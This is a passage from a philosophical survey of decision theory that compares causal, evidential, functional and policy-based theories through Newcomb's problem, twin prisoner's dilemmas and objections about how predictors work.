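The left-hand end is the value of endorsing D in the first problem, and the right-hand end is the value of denying it, so endorsing D cannot have the higher value.

Suppose she gives D a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.5. If she holds the past fixed, H stays at 0.5 on both suppositions, so endorsing D wins with probability at most 0.5 and denying it wins with probability at least 0.5. She therefore has no reason to bet on D, even though she is 90% sure of it. If she holds the laws fixed, endorsing D wins with probability 0.9. But if she also holds the laws fixed in the second problem, with M at $1,000,000 and T at $1,000, raising her hand is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down is worth at most $101,000, so she becomes a one-boxer.

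Elga, a causal theorist, describes several ways out and finds a difficulty in each. The theory could exclude combinations of acts and states that conflict with the laws, as *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) proposes. In Ahmed's case this would leave only losing $1 and gaining $1, so the agent would take Bet 2. The theory could also hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past in the other, but it would then need a way to tell which to hold fixed, and some problems combine the two. Joyce questions whether these are decisions at all. If D is true, one of the agent's acts was impossible all along, so he thinks she can ignore the possibilities in which D is true.

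### Laws as predictors

Fusco replies that the agent's beliefs may change by the time she acts. Fusco treats the laws as a predictor, and H as the proposition that D forecasts a raised hand. As in Death in Damascus, the agent's confidence in a forecast changes as she leans towards an act, and the prizes affect which way she leans.

Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor left $10 in Hoboken if the forecast was that she would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if it was that she would go. She starts out 75% confident that the forecast was Hoboken, so staying is worth $7.50 to her and going is worth $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she becomes surer that the money is there. (Skyrms's model of deliberation keeps her in Hoboken. Fusco's version also permits the trip, since she would be sure by the end of it that going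 was best.)

In a second problem, another predictor paid $20 into her bank account if the forecast was Hoboken, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. Going to Secaucus is $5 better whatever the forecast was, so she goes, and on the way she becomes less confident that the $20 was paid. She began both problems with the same beliefs and chose differently, and both choices were rational according to CDT. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that no single set of probabilities can support both verdicts at the moment of action. If one raised hand settles both of Elga's bets, the payoffs are added together, and neither act dominates unless T is larger than the prize for being right about D. CDT then does not require keeping the hand down.

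Betting on the laws is difficult in a way the New Jersey problems are not, because the prize depends on what the laws are. In the first New Jersey problem, going to Secaucus pays nothing if the forecast was Hoboken, whatever the laws are. But if H is true and the agent keeps her hand down, D is false, and a bet against D wins. Let h be her probability for H at any stage of her deliberation. If supposing an act leaves h unchanged, endorsing D wins with probability at most h, and denying D wins with probability at least h. So endorsing D is never the better bet, even if she changes her mind about H. Elga proves the general result that if D is more likely than not, no way of supposing the acts leaves her probabilities for both H and D unchanged. Fusco says her approach doesn't have to choose between a different past and different laws. That seems right for the New Jersey problems, where the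 laws don't affect the prizes, but wrong for the bet on D.

### Which past facts may vary

Determinism helps the one-boxer less than it might seem to. If an agent had acted differently under the same laws, something in the past would have had to differ, but a different arrangement of a few molecules might be enough to change her act without changing the prediction or filling the empty box. An agent who reasoned this way could take Bet 2 from Bob and still take both of Newcomb's boxes. To conclude that the million would be in the box if she took only that box, she has to hold fixed the predictor's success rather than the box's contents, and determinism gives her no reason to prefer that.

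Fourny accepts that the puzzle is underspecified here, since its wording does not determine which world would have been actual if the agent had chosen differently. His own rule, that the forecast would still have been right, suits a perfect predictor, but it is unclear how to apply it to one who is right 99% of the time. Suppose a one-boxer is unlucky and finds box B empty. If she had taken both boxes, would the forecast have stayed the same and turned out right, or changed and been wrong again? Conditioning avoids the question by averaging over the cases, and with these prizes it gives a threshold of 50.05% accuracy. Preferring the backtracking reading when the predictor is "highly reliable" leaves unspecified how accurate the predictor must be.

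A different forecast would also need a different cause, perhaps that the agent had another disposition when the predictor studied her. But with that disposition she might also have made other choices last year, and be richer or poorer today for reasons unrelated to the boxes. Anyone using a backtracking model has to decide whether to include those differences. Yudkowsky and Soares would change only what depends on the output of her decision function.

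## Subjunctive dependence on a decision function

Horgan and Fourny assume the forecast would still be right if the choice were different, so they let the past vary with the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares also let the forecast vary with the choice, but because they think both depend on the same mathematical function. They ask what else would be different if that function had a different output.

### Two calculators

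Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both compute 6288 + 1048, and the one in Paris shows 7336. Anyone who sees it can be fairly sure that the one in Tokyo also shows 7336, although no signal passes between them. A cosmic ray might have hit one of the circuits, so the match isn't certain. But if neither calculator has made an error, the displays must agree, because the sum has only one answer.

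Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems "subjunctively depends" on the function they compute. The definition also has to cover predictors, which may have only a model of the function, such as a simulation or notes about how the agent thinks. So a system's behaviour subjunctively depends on a function if the system computes or models that function and would behave differently if the function had a different output.

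A scribe who writes down what the Paris calculator shows would write something different if the display were different. This is ordinary causal dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as a kind of subjunctive dependence. A coincidental match between the calculators does not count. Both might happen to be pink, but if the one in Paris were green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

Perhaps the matching displays just have a common cause, since any two calculators on Earth owe their design to some of the same people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe could discover arithmetic independently. Their calculators would agree as well, with no shared history to explain it. (They take no position on whether functions exist as abstract objects. They talk about "the function" because it is simpler than saying that the systems depend on each other.)

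They don't give exact conditions for the relation. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, reconstructs some from their examples. On this reconstruction, B subjunctively depends on A in any of these cases:

- A and B are physical events, and B causally depends on A.
- A states the output of the agent's decision function on some input, and B follows logically from A.
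- A states that output, and B describes the agent's own act.

Read strictly, this leaves out the cases that matter most. A twin's act is not the agent's own act, and it doesn't follow from mathematics alone, because the twin's body might malfunction. To include such cases, the last condition would have to cover anyone who computes or models the function and specify how good the model must be. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms that nobody has yet supplied. The problem doesn't arise for exact copies of the agent, but most predictors are not exact copies.

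### The formula

An FDT agent chooses by the following rule:

FDT(P, G, x) = the option a that gives the highest E(V | do(F = a))

- P is her probability distribution. It covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones, so it might contain a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336.
- G is a graph showing what depends on what, including which physical events depend on which functions.
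- x is what she has observed.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- F is the variable in her model that stands for the output of FDT when its inputs are P, G and x.
- do(F = a) is an intervention that sets F to a.

In the same notation, CDT picks the option with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x). It intervenes on the act, whereas FDT intervenes on the output of the decision function. CDT also conditions on the observation x, which FDT instead makes an input to the function. This second difference matters if the agent has already seen something that depends on the prediction.

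The rule looks circular, because the name of F mentions P and G, and F is part of both. A complete description of the model would seem to need another one inside it, and so on forever. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a theorem, published by the logician Stephen Kleene in 1938, that shows how to construct programs that contain and use accurate descriptions of themselves. One example is a program that prints its own source code. It can be finite because it stores a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template.

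It may also seem that the agent must know what FDT will output before she can work out what it will output. But she only needs a variable for the output, and can leave its value open. A mathematician can write "let n be the number of primes below a million" before counting them. The agent sets F to each option in turn, compares the results and picks the best, and the option she picks is the value of F. (For every other option, she has supposed that a function gives an output it does not give, which is logically impossible. That is a separate difficulty.)

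G is harder to justify than F. Ideally, the agent would have an operator that took any mathematical statement and returned what the world would be like if that statement were true. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define one, so they require her to start with a graph that already shows the dependencies. CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes one such experiment. The agent finds others like her who face the same problem, assigns them acts at random in a way that no predictor could have foreseen, and records what they get.

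Nobody can yet describe a corresponding experiment for a function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They are confident about which arrows to draw in the standard cases, but a graph drawn this way assumes that the forecast depends on the function, so it gives a causal theorist who doubts that dependence no reason to accept it.

### Newcomb's boxes again

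In Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows from F to the agent's act and to the forecast. The rest of the graph is the same as a CDT agent's.

To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets F to "take only box B", which makes it certain that she takes only that box. The predictor models F with 99% accuracy, so with probability 0.99 it forecasts one-boxing and box B is full. She then sets F to "take both boxes" and repeats these steps.

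| | F is one-boxing | F is two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | takes box B only | takes both boxes |
| Chance that the forecast was one-boxing | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Chance that box B is full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Money in box A | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance that the predictor errs | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected utility | $990,000 | $11,000 |

So she one-boxes. The predictor's error rate, the rule for filling box B and the $1,000 are the same in both columns. Everything upstream of F is also the same. This settles how much of the past may vary, which backtracking models leave open, and an FDT agent doesn't have to imagine a different upbringing to go with a different choice. Last year's decisions had other inputs, so they are outputs of other variables and don't change unless G links them to F.

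Yudkowsky and Soares stress that, unlike an agent who conditions on her act, an FDT agent can evaluate an option she is certain not to take, because she can intervene on F regardless of the probabilities she assigns to its values.

They also consider an objection. An FDT agent who understands her own theory knows that she will one-box, so she is already 99% sure that box B is full. Why doesn't she take the extra $1,000, as a CDT agent with the same belief would? They answer that her belief is about the actual world, in which F outputs one-boxing. If she took both boxes, F would have to output two-boxing, and the forecast would be different too, so box B would probably be empty. She thinks it would be a mistake to imagine a different choice without also imagining a different output of the function that the predictor modelled, but she doesn't think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

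This shows that FDT's advice stays the same once the agent expects to follow it, but gives a two-boxer no new reason to accept the hypothetical.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A predictor only has a model of the agent. A twin runs the same decision procedure, which makes the case for dependence on a function easier to see. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, and neither choice causes the other. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are:

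| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the four amounts from Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the million in box B. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent holds the twin's choice fixed, so she defects for the extra $1,000, just as she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

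An FDT agent asks what the decision function she shares with her twin should output. If it outputs cooperation, they both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000; if it outputs defection, they both defect and she gets $1,000. So she cooperates, and she needn't care about her twin or trust her to do so. She would defect against a stranger whose choice did not depend on the same function, because defecting would then pay $1,000 more whatever the stranger did.

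An EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperation is strong evidence that her twin cooperates. FDT and EDT therefore agree in this case, but it does separate FDT from a group of theories that also recommend one-boxing without conditioning on the act.

### Choosing what kind of agent to be

In these theories, the agent intervenes on her disposition or on her policy, the rule that specifies what she does in each situation. Her disposition is an ordinary cause of the forecast, so these theories require no new kind of dependence.

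Barnett develops one version, called policy-based causal decision theory. It keeps Pearl's causal graphs and changes only the place of the intervention:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(Policy = be the kind of agent who does a in this problem)) × U(o)

In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same totals as FDT. Barnett thinks that someone who decides to one-box also chooses to have been the kind of agent who one-boxes, and that the predictor responded to that trait.

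Joyce disagrees, arguing that a two-boxer may wish she had a one-boxer's options but doesn't have them. Barnett replies that a policy is a collection of pairs, each consisting of a problem and an act, so anyone free to choose an act in a given problem is free to choose between the policies that include that pair and those that don't. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the two-boxer can affect what her policy was last Friday, when the predictor studied her. Barnett accepts that a causal theorist can grant the point about freedom and still deny that the effects of a different policy matter to the choice.

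Barnett compares this theory with two earlier ones. In 2012 Wolfgang Spohn defended one-boxing with a graph in which the agent's decision is a common cause of her act and the forecast. He then simplified the graph by removing the decision and drawing an arrow from the act to the forecast. The arrow is shorthand for the common cause he removed, and he denied that it represents backward causation. Barnett thinks that the two theories probably agree, but that Spohn's is harder to apply because Spohn only sketches the rule linking decision situations to acts.

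In Christopher Meacham's more demanding 2010 theory, an agent picks a strategy that covers every decision problem she could face and evaluates it using the probabilities she ought to have had before she had any evidence. His formula doesn't specify whether she should condition on the strategy or intervene on it. Barnett sees little reason to go back to those early probabilities and takes up the philosopher Preston Greene's point that someone thinking about Newcomb's boxes needs to reason from an earlier time but doesn't need to forget what she knows.

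It also matters how much the policy covers. Barnett illustrates this with a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. If she preregistered last year, she gets $100 off. She can't remember whether she did, and gives it probability p. Signing up is then worth:

p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

So she should sign up only if p is at least 0.5. But the best policy over both years is to preregister and then sign up, which earns $50. An agent who chose between such policies would sign up even if she was almost sure she had forgotten to preregister.

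Barnett avoids this by treating two policies as different only if they differ on the act she is deciding about now. If she is really unsure about what she did last year, that act is not part of the policy she controls. The restriction gives the sensible answer, but it fits poorly with the treatment of Newcomb's problem, in which she can suppose that she was a different kind of agent last week. The cases differ because her present choice reveals what the predictor saw in her but, by stipulation, gives her no information about the form.

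### Changing one program or every copy

The difference between a policy and a decision function matters when an agent faces a copy of herself. MacDermott and colleagues describe a twin prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both, but she can find out what that policy does only by making her decision. This raises the question of what it would mean to intervene on her policy.

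On a physical reading, she changes what the code compiled into on her own machine. The twin runs on a different machine, so its policy stays the same. The shared source code explains why the two policies normally match, but it is upstream of the intervention, so it doesn't change either. She therefore holds the twin's choice fixed again and defects.

On a logical reading, she changes what this code compiles into wherever anyone compiles it. Both policies change together, so she cooperates.

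The two readings agree in Newcomb's problem, because the agent's policy causally affects the forecast, so the forecast changes with the policy on either reading. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that choosing a policy instead of an act is enough for one-boxing but not for cooperating with a twin.

| What the agent intervenes on | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | takes both boxes | defects |
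| Her own policy, on the physical reading | takes one box | defects |
| The output of the shared function | takes one box | cooperates |

(An agent who conditions on her policy cooperates as well, and needs to know only how policies and outcomes are correlated. MacDermott and colleagues think this is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it seems to give different advice only in problems that philosophers consider questionably defined.)

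Barnett proposes a way for an agent to cooperate with some twins while considering only physical causes. The policy variable should stand for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. If both twins come from one file of source code, the variable stands for that file. Intervening on the file changes both twins, so the agent cooperates. This is still a causal theory, but the intervention comes earlier in the causal chain than it does on MacDermott and colleagues' physical reading.

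What the agent should do then depends on the history of its code. Barnett describes two versions of the case, in both of which two graduate students build agents with the same decision algorithm. In the first, a professor writes the precise algorithm on a whiteboard and each student builds an agent that follows it. The writing on the board is the policy, and both agents descend from it, so they cooperate. In the second, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to build the same algorithm without talking to each other. Each agent's policy begins with her own student's design, and changing one design doesn't change the other, so the agents defect.

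An FDT agent cooperates in both versions, because the two machines compute the same function however they came to do so. The independently designed agents are like the calculators built by humans and aliens. Barnett objects that their agreement isn't necessary, because the students could have preferred different theories. They could have, but the agents know that the students in fact built the same algorithm. Someone who had read both programs would know that, barring a malfunction, the agents would either both cooperate or both defect, whichever story about the whiteboard was true. It is hard to see why the difference between the stories should change each agent's payoff by $999,000.

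In return, Barnett gets a graph made up only of physical causes and doesn't have to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. But having to find the "earliest" implementation creates other problems. If the universe is deterministic, its initial state fixes what the agent's policy will be, so Barnett has to argue that the initial state doesn't implement the policy. The agent's choice is also supposed to vary what a professor wrote on a whiteboard before the agent existed. A two-boxer who thinks that the contents of box B are beyond her control will probably think the same about the whiteboard.

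### A recent case for intervening on the act

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defends the counterfactual that CDT uses, in which the agent intervenes on her act and the prediction stays the same. The paper represents a decision problem as a set of equations, one for each variable. An agent is a particular set of values for the background factors that feed into the equations. Intervening on her act means replacing its equation with a fixed value. With x for the small sum, z for the large one, A equal to 1 if she takes both boxes and 0 otherwise, and Y equal to 1 if the predictor expected her to take both, the payoff is

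U = xA + z(1 − Y)

The prediction came before the act, so Sjölander does not make Y depend on A. Changing A from 0 to 1 then adds x whatever the value of Y, so she should take both boxes.

Sjölander calls the proposal "personal decision theory" because it tells the agent to maximise her own counterfactual utility. The paper uses "CDT" more narrowly than usual, to mean that the agent picks the act that would have the best average effect if everyone in the population did it. Suppose smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the other 40%. If everyone knew the average effect and followed this version of CDT, they would all smoke, including those it harms. Under the personal theory, each person would do what was best for them. Sjölander suspects that some causal theorists meant the personal theory all along, and the CDT agents in the earlier examples, who use their own probabilities about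 their own boxes, already reason this way.

The paper adds that, for a single agent, causal and evidential utility hardly differ, since an act has the same result whether she chooses it or someone imposes it on her. The rule behind this claim is that imposing the act she actually takes would have changed nothing. It covers only that act, so it doesn't settle what she would have got by choosing the other one, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

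Sjölander ranks the theories using a different intervention, in which a hypothetical policymaker gets a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education. The best theory is the one that would give people the highest average utility. Sjölander proves that the personal theory is best if people's beliefs about the relevant utilities are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts. The proof may not apply to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor might respond to the theory itself, which would violate the second condition.

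Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing forecast would rise if the policymaker imposed CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander shows that CDT does better than EDT only if

Δ < x/z

With $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the boxes, Δ would have to be below 0.001 for people who follow two-boxing theories to earn more. If the predictor remains 99% accurate whichever theory people follow, Δ is 0.98. People who follow EDT then earn $990,000 on average, and those who follow CDT or the personal theory earn $11,000. If the forecast doesn't depend on the theory, Δ is zero, and people who follow the two-boxing theories earn $1,000 more.

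These averages of $990,000 and $11,000 are the values that an FDT agent calculates when she sets F to each option. The policymaker intervenes on the theory people follow, which is upstream of both the act and the prediction, and Sjölander notes the similarity to the decision variables of Levinstein and Soares and of MacDermott and colleagues. So the paper uses one counterfactual to advise the agent and another to evaluate that advice. One can defend this by saying that the policymaker chooses a theory before the predictor makes the prediction, while the agent chooses an act afterwards. But then the reason for two-boxing is the familiar one that the prediction is already in the past, and when the predictor responds to the theory people follow, the paper's own ranking places one-boxing above two-boxing.

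## Which predictors depend on the decision function

FDT recommends one-boxing on the assumption that the predictor models the agent's decision function. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem specifies only that the forecasts are accurate. In a version by the philosopher Howard Sobel, which Barnett quotes, a psychologist has forecast the choices of 200 people and got one wrong. He may have found a gene that predetermines the choice, studied the agent's childhood, or used her answers to Rorschach tests. Sobel leaves the method open because the agent has no causal influence on the forecast in any of these cases, but an FDT agent needs to know the method.

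MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that most ways of predicting an agent would not involve her algorithm. In one example, Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only where she comes from. On the natural reading of functional decision theory (FDT), she should then take both boxes, since her nationality would be the same whatever her decision function output. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because people's intuition that one-boxing is right doesn't seem to depend on the predictor having run a simulation.

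Several commenters on the essay replied that two-boxing is correct here. An Englishwoman who takes one box is still English, so she gives up $1,000 for nothing. EDT also recommends two-boxing if she knows her nationality and how the predictor uses it, because her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. The theories recommend different choices only if the predictor uses a trait that she can't observe in herself, such as a gene.

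Predictions based on past choices are harder to classify, because they depend on her current decision function only if she used it to make those choices. Suppose the predictor has watched her face the same boxes a hundred times and forecasts whatever she chose more often. If she reasons the same way in every round, each past choice was an output of the function she is computing now. Setting that output to one-boxing changes both the record and today's choice, so FDT tells her to take one box. (If she can tell the rounds apart, she can do slightly better. By one-boxing in 51 rounds out of every hundred and two-boxing in 49, she keeps box B full and averages $1,000,490.) But if she adopted FDT only this morning, the record reflects a different way of deciding, and she should take both boxes.

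### How much dependence is enough

A predictor might combine several methods. The following calculation is an original illustration, not one from the literature. Suppose that with probability s the predictor runs the agent's decision function without error and forecasts its output. Otherwise the forecast ignores her, and box B is full with probability b. The FDT values are then:

one-boxing: s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × b × $1,000,000

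two-boxing: (1 − s) × b × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms containing b cancel, so she should one-box when s × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, when s is above 0.1%. The table compares three mixed predictors with one who reads a gene. Half the population carries each of the gene's two variants, and 99% of people with one variant one-box, while 99% of people with the other two-box.

| Predictor's method | Accuracy | One-boxing under FDT | Two-boxing under FDT |
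|---|---|---|---|
| Runs her function 0.1% of the time, otherwise tosses a coin | 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Runs her function 1% of the time, otherwise tosses a coin | 50.5% | $505,000 | $496,000 |
| Runs her function 98% of the time, otherwise tosses a coin | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Reads a gene | 99% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

An FDT agent takes one box from a predictor who is right 50.5% of the time if the prediction depends on her decision function, but takes both boxes from a predictor who reads her genes and is right 99% of the time. An EDT agent who doesn't know which gene variant she carries takes one box from a 99% accurate predictor of either kind.

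The low threshold also matters when she is unsure how the predictor works. Under FDT, she should one-box even if she thinks there is only a 1 in 500 chance that the predictor ran her function correctly, and that the forecast otherwise had nothing to do with her. She should take both boxes only if she is nearly certain that the forecast doesn't depend on her function.

### Predictors that someone could build

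*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes predictors that would need no new technology, although philosophers have often dismissed Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Neal wants each prediction method to be definite enough for ordinary intuitions about causes to apply.

One of these predictors sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. An unscrupulous predictor could learn how often each category one-boxes by running fake trials on people who believe that the boxes and forecasts are real. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population is in a category where 5% one-box, and 20% is in a category where 55% do. If the predictor forecasts each category's more common choice, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can be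 right about 77% of each by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

Working out what people would earn under this scheme, to the nearest thousand dollars, shows why the case is confusing:

| Average winnings | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

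In each group, two-boxers earn $1,000 more than one-boxers, but one-boxers earn far more overall because most of them belong to the small group, where the box is always full. A person who doesn't know her group and conditions on her act uses the last column. If she holds her group fixed, she compares the rows within each of the first two columns and takes both boxes.

Neal thinks she should take both boxes, and is careful to show that EDT would disagree. But if she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she knows before choosing how likely box B is to be full, and EDT two-boxes too. The problem is a real test only if nothing else she knows should change her confidence that the forecast matches her act. This can hold if the categories are based on brain volume or gene variants, which few people know about themselves, or if she knows her category but not how its members choose.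 The greatest threat to this condition is private knowledge, since someone who thinks of an unusually clever argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor's statistics cover people like her.

In a simpler version, everyone gets the same forecast. The predictor finds out what most people in Toronto would do, then fills every box if the majority would one-box and leaves every box empty otherwise. Suppose a Torontonian learns that the majority is 80% of the city, but not which choice it would make. If she initially considers both equally likely and thinks she is typical, her own choice will match the majority's with probability 0.8. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But every box has the same contents, so every two-boxer in Toronto leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. Neal recommends two-boxing here too.

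For the predictor that reads genes, Neal draws on an argument by the philosopher John Pollock. If a test showed whether the agent had the one-boxing or the two-boxing variant, she should take both boxes whatever the result. So she should take both without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for it. Arif Ahmed replied that she faces different problems before and after the test, because her act is a sign of what is in the box only before it. Neal suspects that one-boxers resist Pollock's argument because a single gene is not a believable cause of the choice, and offers the example of a town of Norwegians and Italians instead. The two communities differ in religion, reading, diet and ancestry, and the agent cannot tell which differences matter. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church rolls, library loans, restaurant orders or bowling scores. Neal argues that two-boxing would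 be best under every possible explanation, so the agent doesn't need to know which one is right.

FDT probably gives the same verdicts, although it is less clear that the agent's function has no influence on the statistics. Abram Demski, who defends FDT, raised this in a comment on MacAskill's essay. Suppose the agent is Scottish, and 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that is part of why she two-boxes. If she had one-boxed, perhaps those 10% would have too. Demski points out that this change may be too small to alter the forecast. If two-boxers fell from 95% of Scots to 85%, a predictor who expects her to do what most Scots do would still leave her box empty. But if the predictor filled the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxers, a 10-point rise would be worth $100,000 to her, a hundred times the $1,000 she gives up by one-boxing. I doubt that a shared fairy tale gives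 people a shared decision function, but FDT has no agreed way to rule it out.

Neal's verdict changes to one-boxing when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal argues that such accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts, which is beyond current technology and may be impossible. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and the agent couldn't tell from her experience whether she was the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even CDT recommends one-boxing. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, choosing at random may be better.

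If she cares how much the real participant receives, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is not, so it is better when her probability of being the simulation is above roughly 0.1%. If she cares only about money she will spend herself, and the simulation ends once it has chosen, this argument gives her no reason to one-box.

Neal concludes that CDT is right in every scenario, provided we specify how the predictor works. FDT reaches the same verdicts for different reasons. But if a predictor could work out what the agent's decision function will do without creating anyone who could wonder whether she is simulated, FDT would still recommend one-boxing, while CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal would presumably doubt that such a predictor could be very accurate about a human being.

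### Small changes in the method

MacAskill objects that FDT treats predictions and statistical regularities very differently, although no sharp line separates them. Suppose a physical condition tends to make people one-box and also mechanically causes money to appear in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that someone checks for the condition and fills the boxes of the people who have it. There is now a predictor, so MacAskill expects an FDT agent to one-box. But it seems arbitrary for the advice to reverse because the boxes are now filled by a person, who may barely understand what she is doing.

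A commenter on the essay, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, denied that the advice would reverse. In both cases, the physical condition comes before the agent's decision. The gene reader responds to that condition, which a different output of her decision function would not have changed. This answers the example, since FDT recommends two-boxing whether the gene reader is a brilliant scientist or a machine with a single sensor.

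MacAskill also gives a version that this reply doesn't cover. In a long series of Newcomb problems, the process that fills the box gradually becomes more complicated, until it amounts to a full simulation of the agent. Somewhere in the series FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and it is hard to believe that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

Demski and the other commenter replied that every decision theory has sudden switches. If one hotel slowly raises its price, at some point a traveller will switch to the other. CDT can also switch when the agent's confidence in a causal story drops slightly. These switches are harmless because the two options are almost equally good where they occur. The mixed predictor above is an example, since one-boxing and two-boxing are worth exactly the same at s = 0.1%.

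The reply works only if the dependence grows gradually. Suppose instead that adding one component turns a process that doesn't model the agent's function at all into one that models it with 99% accuracy. According to FDT, one-boxing would lose her $1,000 before the change and gain her $979,000 after it. A hotel guest never faces a jump like that. To avoid it, FDT needs a measure of partial dependence that rises along the series, and nobody has produced one.

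She could be uncertain where the line falls, and grow steadily more confident along the series that the process models her. If the model is 99% accurate, she would switch to one-boxing once her confidence reached about 0.102%, and the switch would again be harmless. But she can be uncertain about where the line falls only if there is a fact about which processes model her function.

### Which function a machine computes

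MacAskill denies that there is such a fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it prints a minus sign where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. The calculator may compute the sum and then reverse the sign, or it may compute exactly what ours does, if the minus sign marks positive numbers in that country. The circuits are the same on both interpretations. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm also depends on how we read its symbols, so FDT gives no definite advice even when the predictor simulates her.

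A commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that the steps and outputs of one correspond exactly to those of the other. Suppose the predictor's simulation works in French, so it outputs "deux boîtes" when the agent outputs "two-box". The agent can compare the pair "one-box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two-box" and "deux boîtes" without deciding whether the two programs are strictly the same.

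The definition of subjunctive dependence supports this reply, because it doesn't require two systems to produce identical symbols. If 6288 + 1048 had been 7337, the ordinary calculator would have shown 7337 instead of 7336, and the foreign one would have shown −7337 instead of −7336. The foreign calculator's display therefore depends on the sum, regardless of what the minus sign means. In Newcomb's problem, the way the boxes are filled also limits how one can interpret the simulation's output. If the output "deux boîtes" makes the machinery leave box B empty, it is a prediction of two-boxing, whatever the words mean elsewhere.

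MacAskill has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on odd symbols. If we can match physical states to steps of a computation freely enough, almost any complex process implements almost any algorithm. If some part of the US economy matched the agent's algorithm, then supposing a different output would also mean supposing a different economy, and that difference could matter far more than the money in the boxes. One could require the match to hold for other inputs as well, just as a working calculator gives the right answer to sums nobody has tried yet. That would exclude matches constructed after the fact, but it wouldn't settle how close a match must be.

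Demski accepts that this is a serious obstacle and that a good account of computation must exclude the economy. He adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on what a brain computes, like FDT, needs physical facts to settle which computation is running. This comparison gives people who hold that view a reason to expect an answer, though it doesn't provide one.

### Changing the source code

One proposal tries to define dependence without identifying functions. Under this proposal, a forecast depends on the agent to the extent that it rests on correlations that would survive a change in her source code, the program that determines how she acts. For example, a designer might choose the agent's program before sending her to face the boxes. If the forecast would tend to match her act whichever program the designer chose, it depends on her in this sense.

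The gene reader's prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people one-box, 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. If a designer rewrites a brown-eyed agent's program so that she takes both boxes, her eyes stay brown, so the box stays full and she gets $1,001,000. The same is true if the predictor reads a hidden gene, as long as the designer can change how she decides without changing the gene.

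It is less clear what changing a person's program would involve. If the gene shapes the decision rule, a designer could rewire the person's brain and leave the gene alone, or could choose a different gene and let it build a different brain. The forecast would be wrong after the first change and right after the second. The verdict therefore depends on how far back the designer intervenes, just as it did for whether twins cooperate under Barnett's policy-based theory.

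Suppose a predictor bases its prediction on a hundred earlier rounds. The prediction depends on the designer's choice of program if the designer chose the program before those rounds, because the same program made the earlier choices. If the designer installed a new program after those rounds, the prediction doesn't depend on that choice.

The test also works for the calculator with altered signs when a predictor uses one to run the agent's program. If the designer changes the program before the predictor copies it, the predictor's machine prints something different too. The designer can check whether the forecast changes without deciding whether the minus sign means "negative" or whether the two machines "really" compute the same function.

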